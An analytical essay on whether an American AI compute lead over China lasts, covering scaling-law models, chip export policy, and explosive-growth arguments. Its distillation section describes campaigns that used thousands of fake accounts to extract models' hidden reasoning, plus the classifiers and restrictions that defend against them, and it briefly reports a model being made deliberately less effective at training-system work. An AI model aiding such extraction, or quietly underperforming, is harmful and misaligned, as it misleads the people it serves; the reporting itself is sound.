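Researchers score a language model's predictions with a number called loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of models and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. One version of this scaling law is:

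L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The 1.7 is a floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable, so more compute can reduce only the first term. Ten times as much compute removes only 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes nearly 90 times as much. Going from 10²² to 10²³ operations lowers the loss by 0.125, while going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by only 0.043.

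In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent. A billion dollars would bring it to about 80 per cent, and a trillion dollars only to 90. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models.

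Three researchers at MIT then asked what happens when one developer far outspends another. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every model it trains. The leader raises its budget 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's about 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57). After t years the gap between their losses is:

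gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is how far above the floor both developers start. Each year the leader removes 34 per cent of its remaining loss above the floor and the follower removes 19 per cent. At first both have the same amount left, so the leader improves faster and the gap opens. Later the leader has so little left to remove that the follower improves by more each year, and the gap closes. It is widest when the two are improving at the same speed, which calculus puts at:

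t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Leader's budget ÷ follower's | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.423 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

After ten years the leader is spending 336,000 times as much on compute as the follower, but the performance gap between them is less than half its peak size. When the gap peaks depends on the scaling law's exponent. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, it peaks after about ten years.

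The real-world data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and found that the gap in scores on a broad knowledge test had narrowed sharply. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

A small gap in loss can also matter. According to a formula in the same paper, an ideal observer who saw both models' predictions would need about 13 tokens of text to tell which was better when the gap is widest and about 30 after ten years, so the models become more alike but remain easy to tell apart.

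In this model, the leader's time lead keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. The follower needs 1.93 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so it reaches the leader's year-5 level nearly five years late and the leader's year-10 level more than nine years late.

China is much better placed than this imaginary follower, because Chinese developers' budgets are growing too. Suppose America starts with 16 times as much compute and both countries' effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The gap in loss then shrinks by 34 per cent a year, starting in the first year, while the time lead stays at just over 12 months. So diminishing returns reduce how much better the leader's models are, at least when measured by loss, but they don't shorten its lead in months.

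### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Loss has a floor, so two models that keep improving must end up close together. Many other measures of ability have no such limit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, corrected the earlier argument on this point, and all three of its authors took part. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between a fast-growing developer and a slow-growing one eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They proved that every measure with a ceiling is meek. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof assumes that the measure grows in a reasonably regular way.)

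The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. If the leader's compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower's 3.92-fold, the logarithm of each grows steadily, and in the long run the leader's logarithm is 1.93 times the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66, so a measure that grows in proportion to log log C leaves a constant gap. The gap eventually disappears if the measure grows more slowly than that, and keeps widening if it grows faster. Very few useful measures grow slowly enough to stop the gap from widening, since raising compute a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09.

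Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the code after every few hours of work and wants it to be right as often as possible. Because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, this engineer will find less and less difference between the leader's model and the follower's. The second wants the AI to complete the longest task it can with tolerable reliability. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer will always prefer the leader's model.

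Both engineers could be using the same pair of models. If a task fails whenever any step fails, the longest task a model completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ e steps, where e is its error rate per step. Suppose the follower's model gets 2 per cent of steps wrong and the leader's 1 per cent. Their success rates per step differ by one percentage point, and they complete tasks of about 35 and 69 steps half the time. Suppose that a few years later the error rates are 0.2 per cent and 0.05 per cent. The success rates per step now differ by only 0.15 points, but the tasks are about 350 and 1,390 steps long.

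Error is roughly proportional to the loss above the floor, so halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At the growth rates above, the leader halves its error rate about every 20 months and the fixed-budget follower about every three years and three months. The leader's advantage in number of halvings keeps growing, but each further halving matters less to someone who only needs the code to be right nearly all the time.

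Both descriptions can be true at once, as they are in chess. Engines with more compute keep beating engines with less, but an engine on a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion, so a stronger engine doesn't help anyone who only wants to beat humans.

Better models increase some cyber attack risks more than others. Once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a known software vulnerability or automate a phishing campaign, a better model adds little to that danger. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers to reach such thresholds eventually. But attackers also want to hit more targets, work faster and adapt to active defenders, and those abilities have no obvious ceiling. A follower would probably be able to break into systems that nobody had updated but struggle against a defender who used the leader's model well.

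Research ability is closer to what the second engineer wants, because there are always longer projects and harder problems. So if diminishing returns shrink the gap in loss, that is weak evidence that the gap in research ability will shrink too. This limits the argument from diminishing returns, because people who expect a compute lead to compound rely mainly on automated research. Still, copying a discovery is usually much easier than making it, so a follower with weaker research ability can benefit from the leader's results.

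The value of a small lead in AI depends on the military use. Software that identifies vehicles in satellite images can become nearly perfect, after which a better model adds little. When two sides' drones fight each other, the outcome depends on which side's are better, and a small advantage could decide it. In a winner-take-all contest, the leader can keep winning even as the gap shrinks towards zero. Chance makes real contests less one-sided than that, and neither paper shows how large an advantage a country would need to win a war.

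Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls restricting a rival's compute can sustain a lasting gap where ability has no ceiling, but only delay the rival where there is a ceiling. The delay may be long, because on most meek measures the gap widens before it narrows. The original loss argument is also less certain for the newest models. It describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models by trial and error and on data that other models have produced. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these methods.

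### How methods spread

Both papers treat better algorithms as available to everyone at once. In practice they reach followers through several channels, some much faster than others.

The easiest way for a follower to learn a leader's methods is to read its published papers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Leading American labs now publish much less about their methods, so followers learn less from papers than they once did.

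Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that never appears in papers, including which ideas failed. This happens constantly between American labs. Job changes probably help China less, since most of the researchers in Qian's figures stayed at American institutions.

Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and adapt. A follower who uses an open model avoids the cost of pre-training. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so American companies can benefit from Chinese work too. The American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

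Open weights also help people who only want to run a model. The price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, by the slowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues found. Someone with a fixed budget for running models can therefore run much larger ones each year, and catches up with the frontier faster than someone with a fixed budget for training them.

Followers can learn even from a model whose design is secret, because it shows them what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did much better at mathematics and programming because it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and did not explain the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Knowing that the approach worked must have saved DeepSeek from using its scarce chips on less promising ideas. According to *China-Based Artificial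 Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), DeepSeek also used distillation to train R1.

### What distillation adds

Distillation can save a follower much of the computing power that post-training requires. Part of that computing power goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most attempts at a hard problem fail but still use chip time. A stronger model's worked answer gives the follower a successful attempt straight away.

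Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

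Followers can use distillation to track the frontier closely. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower with access to the latest model can learn from it without waiting for a paper to be published or a researcher to change jobs.

The number of exchanges measures the followers' effort rather than their gains. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy and believe it makes the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Klein added that advanced chips still mattered very much.

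The benefits of distillation are very uneven, according to the newsletter Interconnects. A lab that hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill can improve enormously by copying a model that is good at it. But most distillation is more routine, and developers use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company records and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In an article published by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters also reported that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

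Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's design. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can invent a better design and also train the model on a competitor's answers.

If everything a follower learns from the leader lets it reach a given level with a third of the compute (a made-up figure), and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the follower gets there just over five months sooner. That would remove a large part, but not all, of the 13-month lead that a 16-to-1 compute advantage implies.

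### Copying someone who is still moving

Supporters of export controls reply that a follower can never take the lead by copying. A student model improves by imitating answers that are better than its own, so it has less to learn as it gets closer to its teacher and nothing to learn once it has caught up. To go further, the follower has to make new discoveries, which takes experiments and chips.

This is right about pure copying, but followers do more than copy. The American agencies report that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities from each American model, and a model that copies several others could become more versatile than any one of them. Followers also invent methods themselves, and they can use the compute they save by copying to run more experiments. A follower can also undermine the leader's strategy without overtaking the leader. If Chinese developers can stay six months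 behind by copying, America will not get the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, however many chips it has.

Much therefore depends on whether the leaders can stop the copying, and since the summer of 2026 they have tried much harder. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September, describes an effort to extract the private reasoning of the company's models, the working a model does before it answers. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and stopped related activity by more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

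By October Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and begun blocking networks of fake accounts sooner. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these measures left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. In November OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an even larger improvement. In internal tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request worked 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

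These figures measure how much reasoning escapes, not how much followers learn from it. To test the difference, OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the first copy usually did better. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of compute tested, and the second copy did better when both had less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). So hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a great deal from ordinary answers.

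Anthropic has also tried to stop competitors from using its models as research assistants. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude would be less effective at tasks such as building the systems that train frontier models. If this works, a better Claude will speed up Anthropic's research more than its rivals'.

Reports from China suggest that the defences are having an effect. Employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information that extracting the complete reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible (*Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*). SBS News reports an estimate from inside DeepSeek that the gap would grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation stopped entirely. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model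 development*, Z.AI missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards. The new limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. Because both restrictions are tightening at nearly the same time, it will be hard to say how much of any slowdown each one caused.

In the MIT model, greater secrecy could let the leader keep a large advantage for many more years. If the leader's methods still improve 2.8-fold a year but the follower's improve only 1.5-fold, because fewer discoveries reach it, the gap in loss peaks at 0.37 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is 0.25 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the follower will still converge eventually on any measure with a ceiling, as long as some progress is shared.

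One developer's defences can't stop distillation on their own. Chinese developers have been rushing to distil Google's latest Gemini models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their protections, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Followers have also bought records of legitimate users' conversations with American models, which a provider can hardly prevent by watching its own accounts.

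The defences also cost money. Anthropic turned away business worth trillions of paid tokens, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. A developer could stop distillation completely by keeping its best models for its own use, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. As long as American companies need customers to finance their compute lead, they must keep showing their models' answers to the public, and some of these will reach competitors.

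## The case for selling chips to keep rivals on American technology

Nvidia's Jensen Huang also believes that an early lead compounds, but he means a lead in the number of people who build on Nvidia's chips. He thinks America puts that lead at risk by refusing to sell in China.

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that the company has been developing for about 20 years. Developers want their programs to run on as many machines as possible, so the platform with the most chips in use attracts the most developers. Their software makes the chips more useful, so customers buy more of them. Huang calls this a flywheel and says that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use. This is compounding in the strict sense, because the more users the platform has, the faster it gains new ones. The result is ecosystem lock-in, in which switching is expensive for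 a company that has built its software and trained its staff around one maker's chips.

A rival can start the same loop if it has a large market to itself, and Huang fears that export controls have given Huawei such a market.

### Five layers and half the developers

Dwarkesh Patel questioned Jensen Huang about chip exports in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast episode. Huang described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, applications at the top, and chips and models in between. He wants America to win every layer, and he accused supporters of export controls of "causing one layer of the AI industry to lose an entire market" to benefit another.

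According to Huang, China has half of the world's AI developers and contributes more open models than any other country. Engineers tune a model to the chips they have, so China's open models will run best on Nvidia's chips if Chinese engineers have them. If those engineers have Huawei's chips instead, people who download the models in India, Africa or the Middle East will have a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He cites telecoms equipment as a warning, blaming American policy for pushing American companies out of most of the world in that industry.

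Egan, who would block sales to China, also uses telecoms as a precedent. Egan and Huang both think a country will be slow to replace a supplier once it has built around one. They disagree about whether America has to sell to China to keep other countries on American technology. Huang thinks it does because Chinese open models are spreading.

ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* examined each layer and concluded that only Nvidia and AMD gain commercially from exporting AI chips to China. American model developers, for example, would face better-equipped competitors. The interests of the five layers therefore conflict, and someone who wants to win all five still has to decide which to put first.

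Some of Huang's defenders also argue that when Nvidia wins a Chinese order, it earns money for its next chip and a Chinese competitor loses the same money. Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot* calls this "revenue denial." The argument about Nvidia's earnings is weak. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion last year, and Patel put Nvidia's revenue at $60 billion a quarter, so even the whole Chinese market would add only about a fifth to Nvidia's annual revenue. Nvidia also had enough cash to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to reports that Patel cited. The argument about the competitor's loss is more serious, because Huawei has far fewer other customers.

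### Would Chinese customers stay?

Patel objected that selling good products in China had not locked customers in before. Tesla sold excellent electric cars there and Apple excellent phones, yet Chinese brands now dominate both markets. Huang answered that computing platforms are hard to leave, whereas drivers can easily switch to another make of car. He cited x86 and Arm, the families of processor designs used in most personal computers and phones.

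That is a fair answer about cars, but American AI labs have been fairly willing to switch computing platforms. Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic had trained arguably two of the world's three best models on TPUs, Google's own chips. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI has a deal with AMD and is designing its own chip. Huang replied that changing platforms takes a lot of work, that models don't run better elsewhere, and that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". Google and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic when Nvidia was in no position to, and Anthropic used their chips in return.

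This explanation weakens the case for lock-in in China. If a leading lab will leave CUDA for enough money, the Chinese government can offer that money too. Lock-in is probably strongest among the thousands of small companies that can't afford to rewrite their software, and weakest among the few that train frontier models, which are the ones export controls are mainly meant to slow. AI may also be making it cheaper to switch. Much of the work is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a particular calculation on a particular chip. As Patel noted, a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and fast, and AI learns such tasks quickly.

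The argument about open models requires a model tuned for Huawei to run better on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's newest ones, and Patel doubted that tuning could achieve so much. He rated Huawei's Ascend 910C at between a third and a half of an H200. Since a B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic as an H200, it does about seven to ten times as much as a 910C. Huang said that when Nvidia's engineers tune a lab's software, the model often runs between 1.5 and 3 times as fast. If tuning for Huawei gives a similar speedup, it could cancel out the H200's advantage but nowhere near all of the B300's. Anyone can also retune an open model for Nvidia, because the weights are public.

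Huawei could still win customers with low prices, and Huang expects Huawei's chips to improve. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times as energy-efficient as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but that better transistors account for only a 75 per cent gain. The rest came from better design and software, which Chinese engineers can work on without the most advanced factories.

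Huang also told Patel that Chinese open models were still built on Nvidia's technology. By then the controls were three and a half years old, and Huang had said months earlier that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had shrunk to zero. Chinese developers evidently rely heavily on CUDA, which they could keep using on older, rented and smuggled chips. But if they rely on it that heavily, America can lose several years of sales and still keep them on its technology. Huang believes the move away from American technology has already begun, because the controls have forced Chinese companies to concentrate on their own designs, though he added that it was "not too late".

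### How many Huawei chips does an Nvidia chip replace?

Patel accused Huang of contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better and that Chinese developers would do exactly the same work without them. Huang saw no conflict. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," he said.

His answer explains why Huawei gets the orders when Nvidia is shut out, but not why better chips would leave Chinese labs no stronger. When Patel pressed the point, Huang said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, and added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

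Whether the two claims fit together depends on how many Huawei chips each Nvidia chip replaces. Suppose Nvidia sells Chinese companies 100 units of compute:

| Cut in Huawei orders | Compute China gains | Sales Huawei loses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0 | 100 |
| 40 units | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the top row, Huang is right on both points, since China could have done without Nvidia and Huawei loses the business. In the bottom row, Huawei sells every chip it can make with or without Nvidia's sale, so the sale adds to China's compute. So Nvidia's sales can take revenue from Huawei only to the extent that they don't add to China's compute.

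As long as Chinese labs are as short of chips as they say, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth. The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei made enough chips to satisfy its home market, because Nvidia's sales would then displace Huawei's. Huang can reply that sales during the shortage still keep developers used to CUDA, which would make it harder for them to switch later. That is a real benefit to America, but the same sales would give China more compute today.

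### Enough compute or more compute

Patel opened the discussion of exports by bringing up Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. He asked whether it would threaten American security if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and that China has plenty of capacity of that kind and amount. He said China's 7-nanometre chips are roughly as good as Hopper, the generation on which developers trained most of today's models. He added that electricity is so plentiful in China that companies can connect four or ten times as many chips without worrying about wasted power. He said China had "already reached that threshold and beyond" for the dangers Patel had in mind.

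This is a threshold view of compute. Once a country has enough chips to build a dangerous model, more chips add little to the danger. Patel took a marginal view, in which every additional chip helps.

The threshold view is reasonable about whether a country can train a given model, but it leaves out how long training takes. A training run that takes 17 days on 10,000 H100s takes about 170 days on 1,000. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as America had, and credited that gap for the head start that Mythos gave defenders. The number of chips also matters after training, because each copy of a model needs chip time to run, and a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand.

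ChinaTalk agrees with Patel and adds that armed forces, like everyone else, can always use more compute. But it doubts that being first with a cyber weapon is much of an advantage for long, since defenders can isolate their networks. That limits the harm extra chips do through hacking, though not through other military uses.

Huang's point about electricity weakens his case, because a country with empty, fully powered data centres and too few chips can use every chip it buys straight away. He also insists that America should always have more compute than anyone else, which would be pointless if compute stopped mattering at some threshold. When he asked Patel to acknowledge that any additional sale benefits American industry, he counted the revenue from each extra chip and left out the danger it adds.

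Huang has a good argument against anyone who hopes that controls will stop China from ever building a model like Mythos, because that would require leaving China with almost no compute. Most supporters of controls, however, want to delay China, which doesn't require cutting its compute that far. Huang also argued that some sales wouldn't matter because America has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, but Parrack estimates that it has nine times as much as China.

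To prevent misuse, Huang would rely on talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk calls this wilfully naive, noting that a hacking truce between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months.

### Selling the second-best chip

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the government approved H200 exports to China, made a narrower case for selling China older chips while withholding the best ones. Sacks and others argued that exporting chips like the H200 discourages Chinese competitors, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*.

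The policy requires a chip that is good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's, but not good enough for them to catch up with American labs. On paper, the H200 fits well. It is two to three times as good as the 910C by Patel's comparison, and has less than a third of the B300's arithmetic speed. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as Huang says Huawei's customers do, so the number of chips sold matters as much as their quality. The January 2026 rule limits sales to half the number that American customers have received, which could still be a very large number.

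The right chip to sell also changes whenever Nvidia or Huawei releases a new one, and China may refuse chips it considers too outdated. In December 2025 Huang told reporters that Nvidia could not degrade the chips it sold to China because "They won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Beijing had already in effect blocked the weaker H20 since about August of that year. The H200 performs roughly six times as well as the H20, so it is much more attractive to Chinese buyers but also adds much more to China's compute.

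### Beijing rations the H200

The United States tested the lock-in argument when it approved sales of the H200 to China. By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips, nearly three times the number Nvidia had in stock, Asia Financial reports. At about $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion.

Chinese officials then told customs agents not to let H200s into the country and instructed technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) adds that Beijing had considered a quota system that would require H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips.

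Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), leading AI companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. That is under a tenth of what companies had ordered in January. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), understood that each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland.

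Some analysts read the January restrictions as a bargaining tactic before President Trump's planned visit in April. That may be part of the explanation, but Beijing was still rationing the chips in the summer.

This episode partly supports Huang's argument. Chinese companies still tried to buy Nvidia's chips in very large numbers after years of export controls, and Beijing evidently believed that unrestricted imports would hurt its own chipmakers. Both facts suggest that companies are reluctant to leave Nvidia's platform. But lock-in depends on customers being free to choose, and China's government can overrule its companies. It can accept the cost of switching for the sake of independence, even when no company would.

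Rationing also changes what America gets in return for its chips. Beijing can allow in Nvidia's chips for jobs that Chinese chips do badly, chiefly training large models, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China gets the extra compute where it is most useful, while Huawei keeps most of the customers Nvidia hoped to win. Chips that Chinese companies use abroad keep their engineers on CUDA, but they don't add to Nvidia's share of the market in China.

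Dossier compares chips to rare earths, the metals that give China leverage over American manufacturers. China got that leverage by exporting them until its customers could not easily do without them, and Dossier argues that America could do the same with chips. The comparison supports the idea that customers can stay dependent for years after they notice the problem. However, American companies bought Chinese rare earths freely while their dependence was growing. Beijing is trying to stop its companies from becoming dependent on American chips, and each time Washington cuts off a chip, Beijing has another reason to do so.

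### What Nvidia asks for now

Nvidia has asked for less since Huang returned as chief executive in late November 2026. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities, and to change the limits as technology advances. It also supported legislation to give the new rule on remote access a firmer legal basis. That support is hard to reconcile with what Huang told Patel in April, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia are working on the American platform, and the rule will push some of them off it.

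The underlying argument has changed less. In written remarks to House members on 1 December, Huang accepted that national security requires some limits on sales but warned that a total ban would spur China to build up its own industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against controls, because without Nvidia, Huawei has a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips.

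Two days later, Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a milder version. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and have the most of them. But he did not mention Huawei in the statement or ask for permission to sell to China, and he promised to comply fully with whatever policy the government chose.

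Huang also told senators, with regret, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He and Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China, which had made sales look safer. Nvidia will now require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify where their chips are. The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the end of November, and Huang conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

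The limits on quantity that Nvidia now accepts are hard to reconcile with the lock-in argument. To keep Chinese developers on CUDA and deprive Huawei of scale, Nvidia would have to supply a large part of the Chinese market. A small quota would leave most of that market to Huawei, and Chinese labs would presumably use the few chips they got for the training runs that the US government most wants to slow down.

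## The case that transformative AI or explosive growth overtakes today's lead

Supporters and opponents of selling chips to China both assume that today's chip counts and market shares will still matter in ten years. Others doubt this because they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Growth might then become so fast that a head start of a few months is decisive. Or the American lead might stop mattering, because computing power built later would dwarf it or because no country would be in a position to win.

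### Why the form of growth matters

An economy grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage every year. In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, which is about 2.3 per cent a year. If two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 both grow at that rate, they reach 120 and 80 after 30 years. The larger one still produces 60 per cent of the total, and its share stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate.

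Under superexponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) why advanced AI might cause this. Today a country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output to spend. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

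He illustrates the idea with this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets the pace. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate equals k times output, so an economy twice the size grows at twice the rate. Take the economies of 60 and 40 again, and let k be 1/6000:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
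|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 1% | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 2% | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so it can only describe growth until some resource runs out. Before then, the leader's share of the total rises from three fifths to nearly all, even though its only advantage is its size at the start.

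The follower, however, always stays 50 years behind the leader on the same curve. Its output is 60 in year 50, the same as the leader's in year 0, and 120 in year 100, the same as the leader's in year 50. So a lead can compound when we measure it as a ratio but stay constant when we measure it in time.

### What six months is worth

The same holds for a lead of months. If both sides' output doubles at regular intervals, the leader is ahead by a ratio of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). For a lag of six months:

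| Output doubles every | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 |
| year | 1.4 |
| month | 64 |

At today's pace, an economy six months ahead of another is about 1 per cent larger. If output doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as large. Davidson thinks both mental work and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued both sides of whether a six-month lead would stay six months long while everything sped up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he wrote that he believed the strongest country could, several times in the past 300 years, have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, partly because new warships and aircraft made old ones useless. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a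 lead of between three years and about four months would have the same effect. He put the chance that a single AI project would get far enough ahead to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. As he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and everyone discovers 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If everyone starts discovering 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

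Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one of which starts three seconds earlier. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in time becomes much smaller. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

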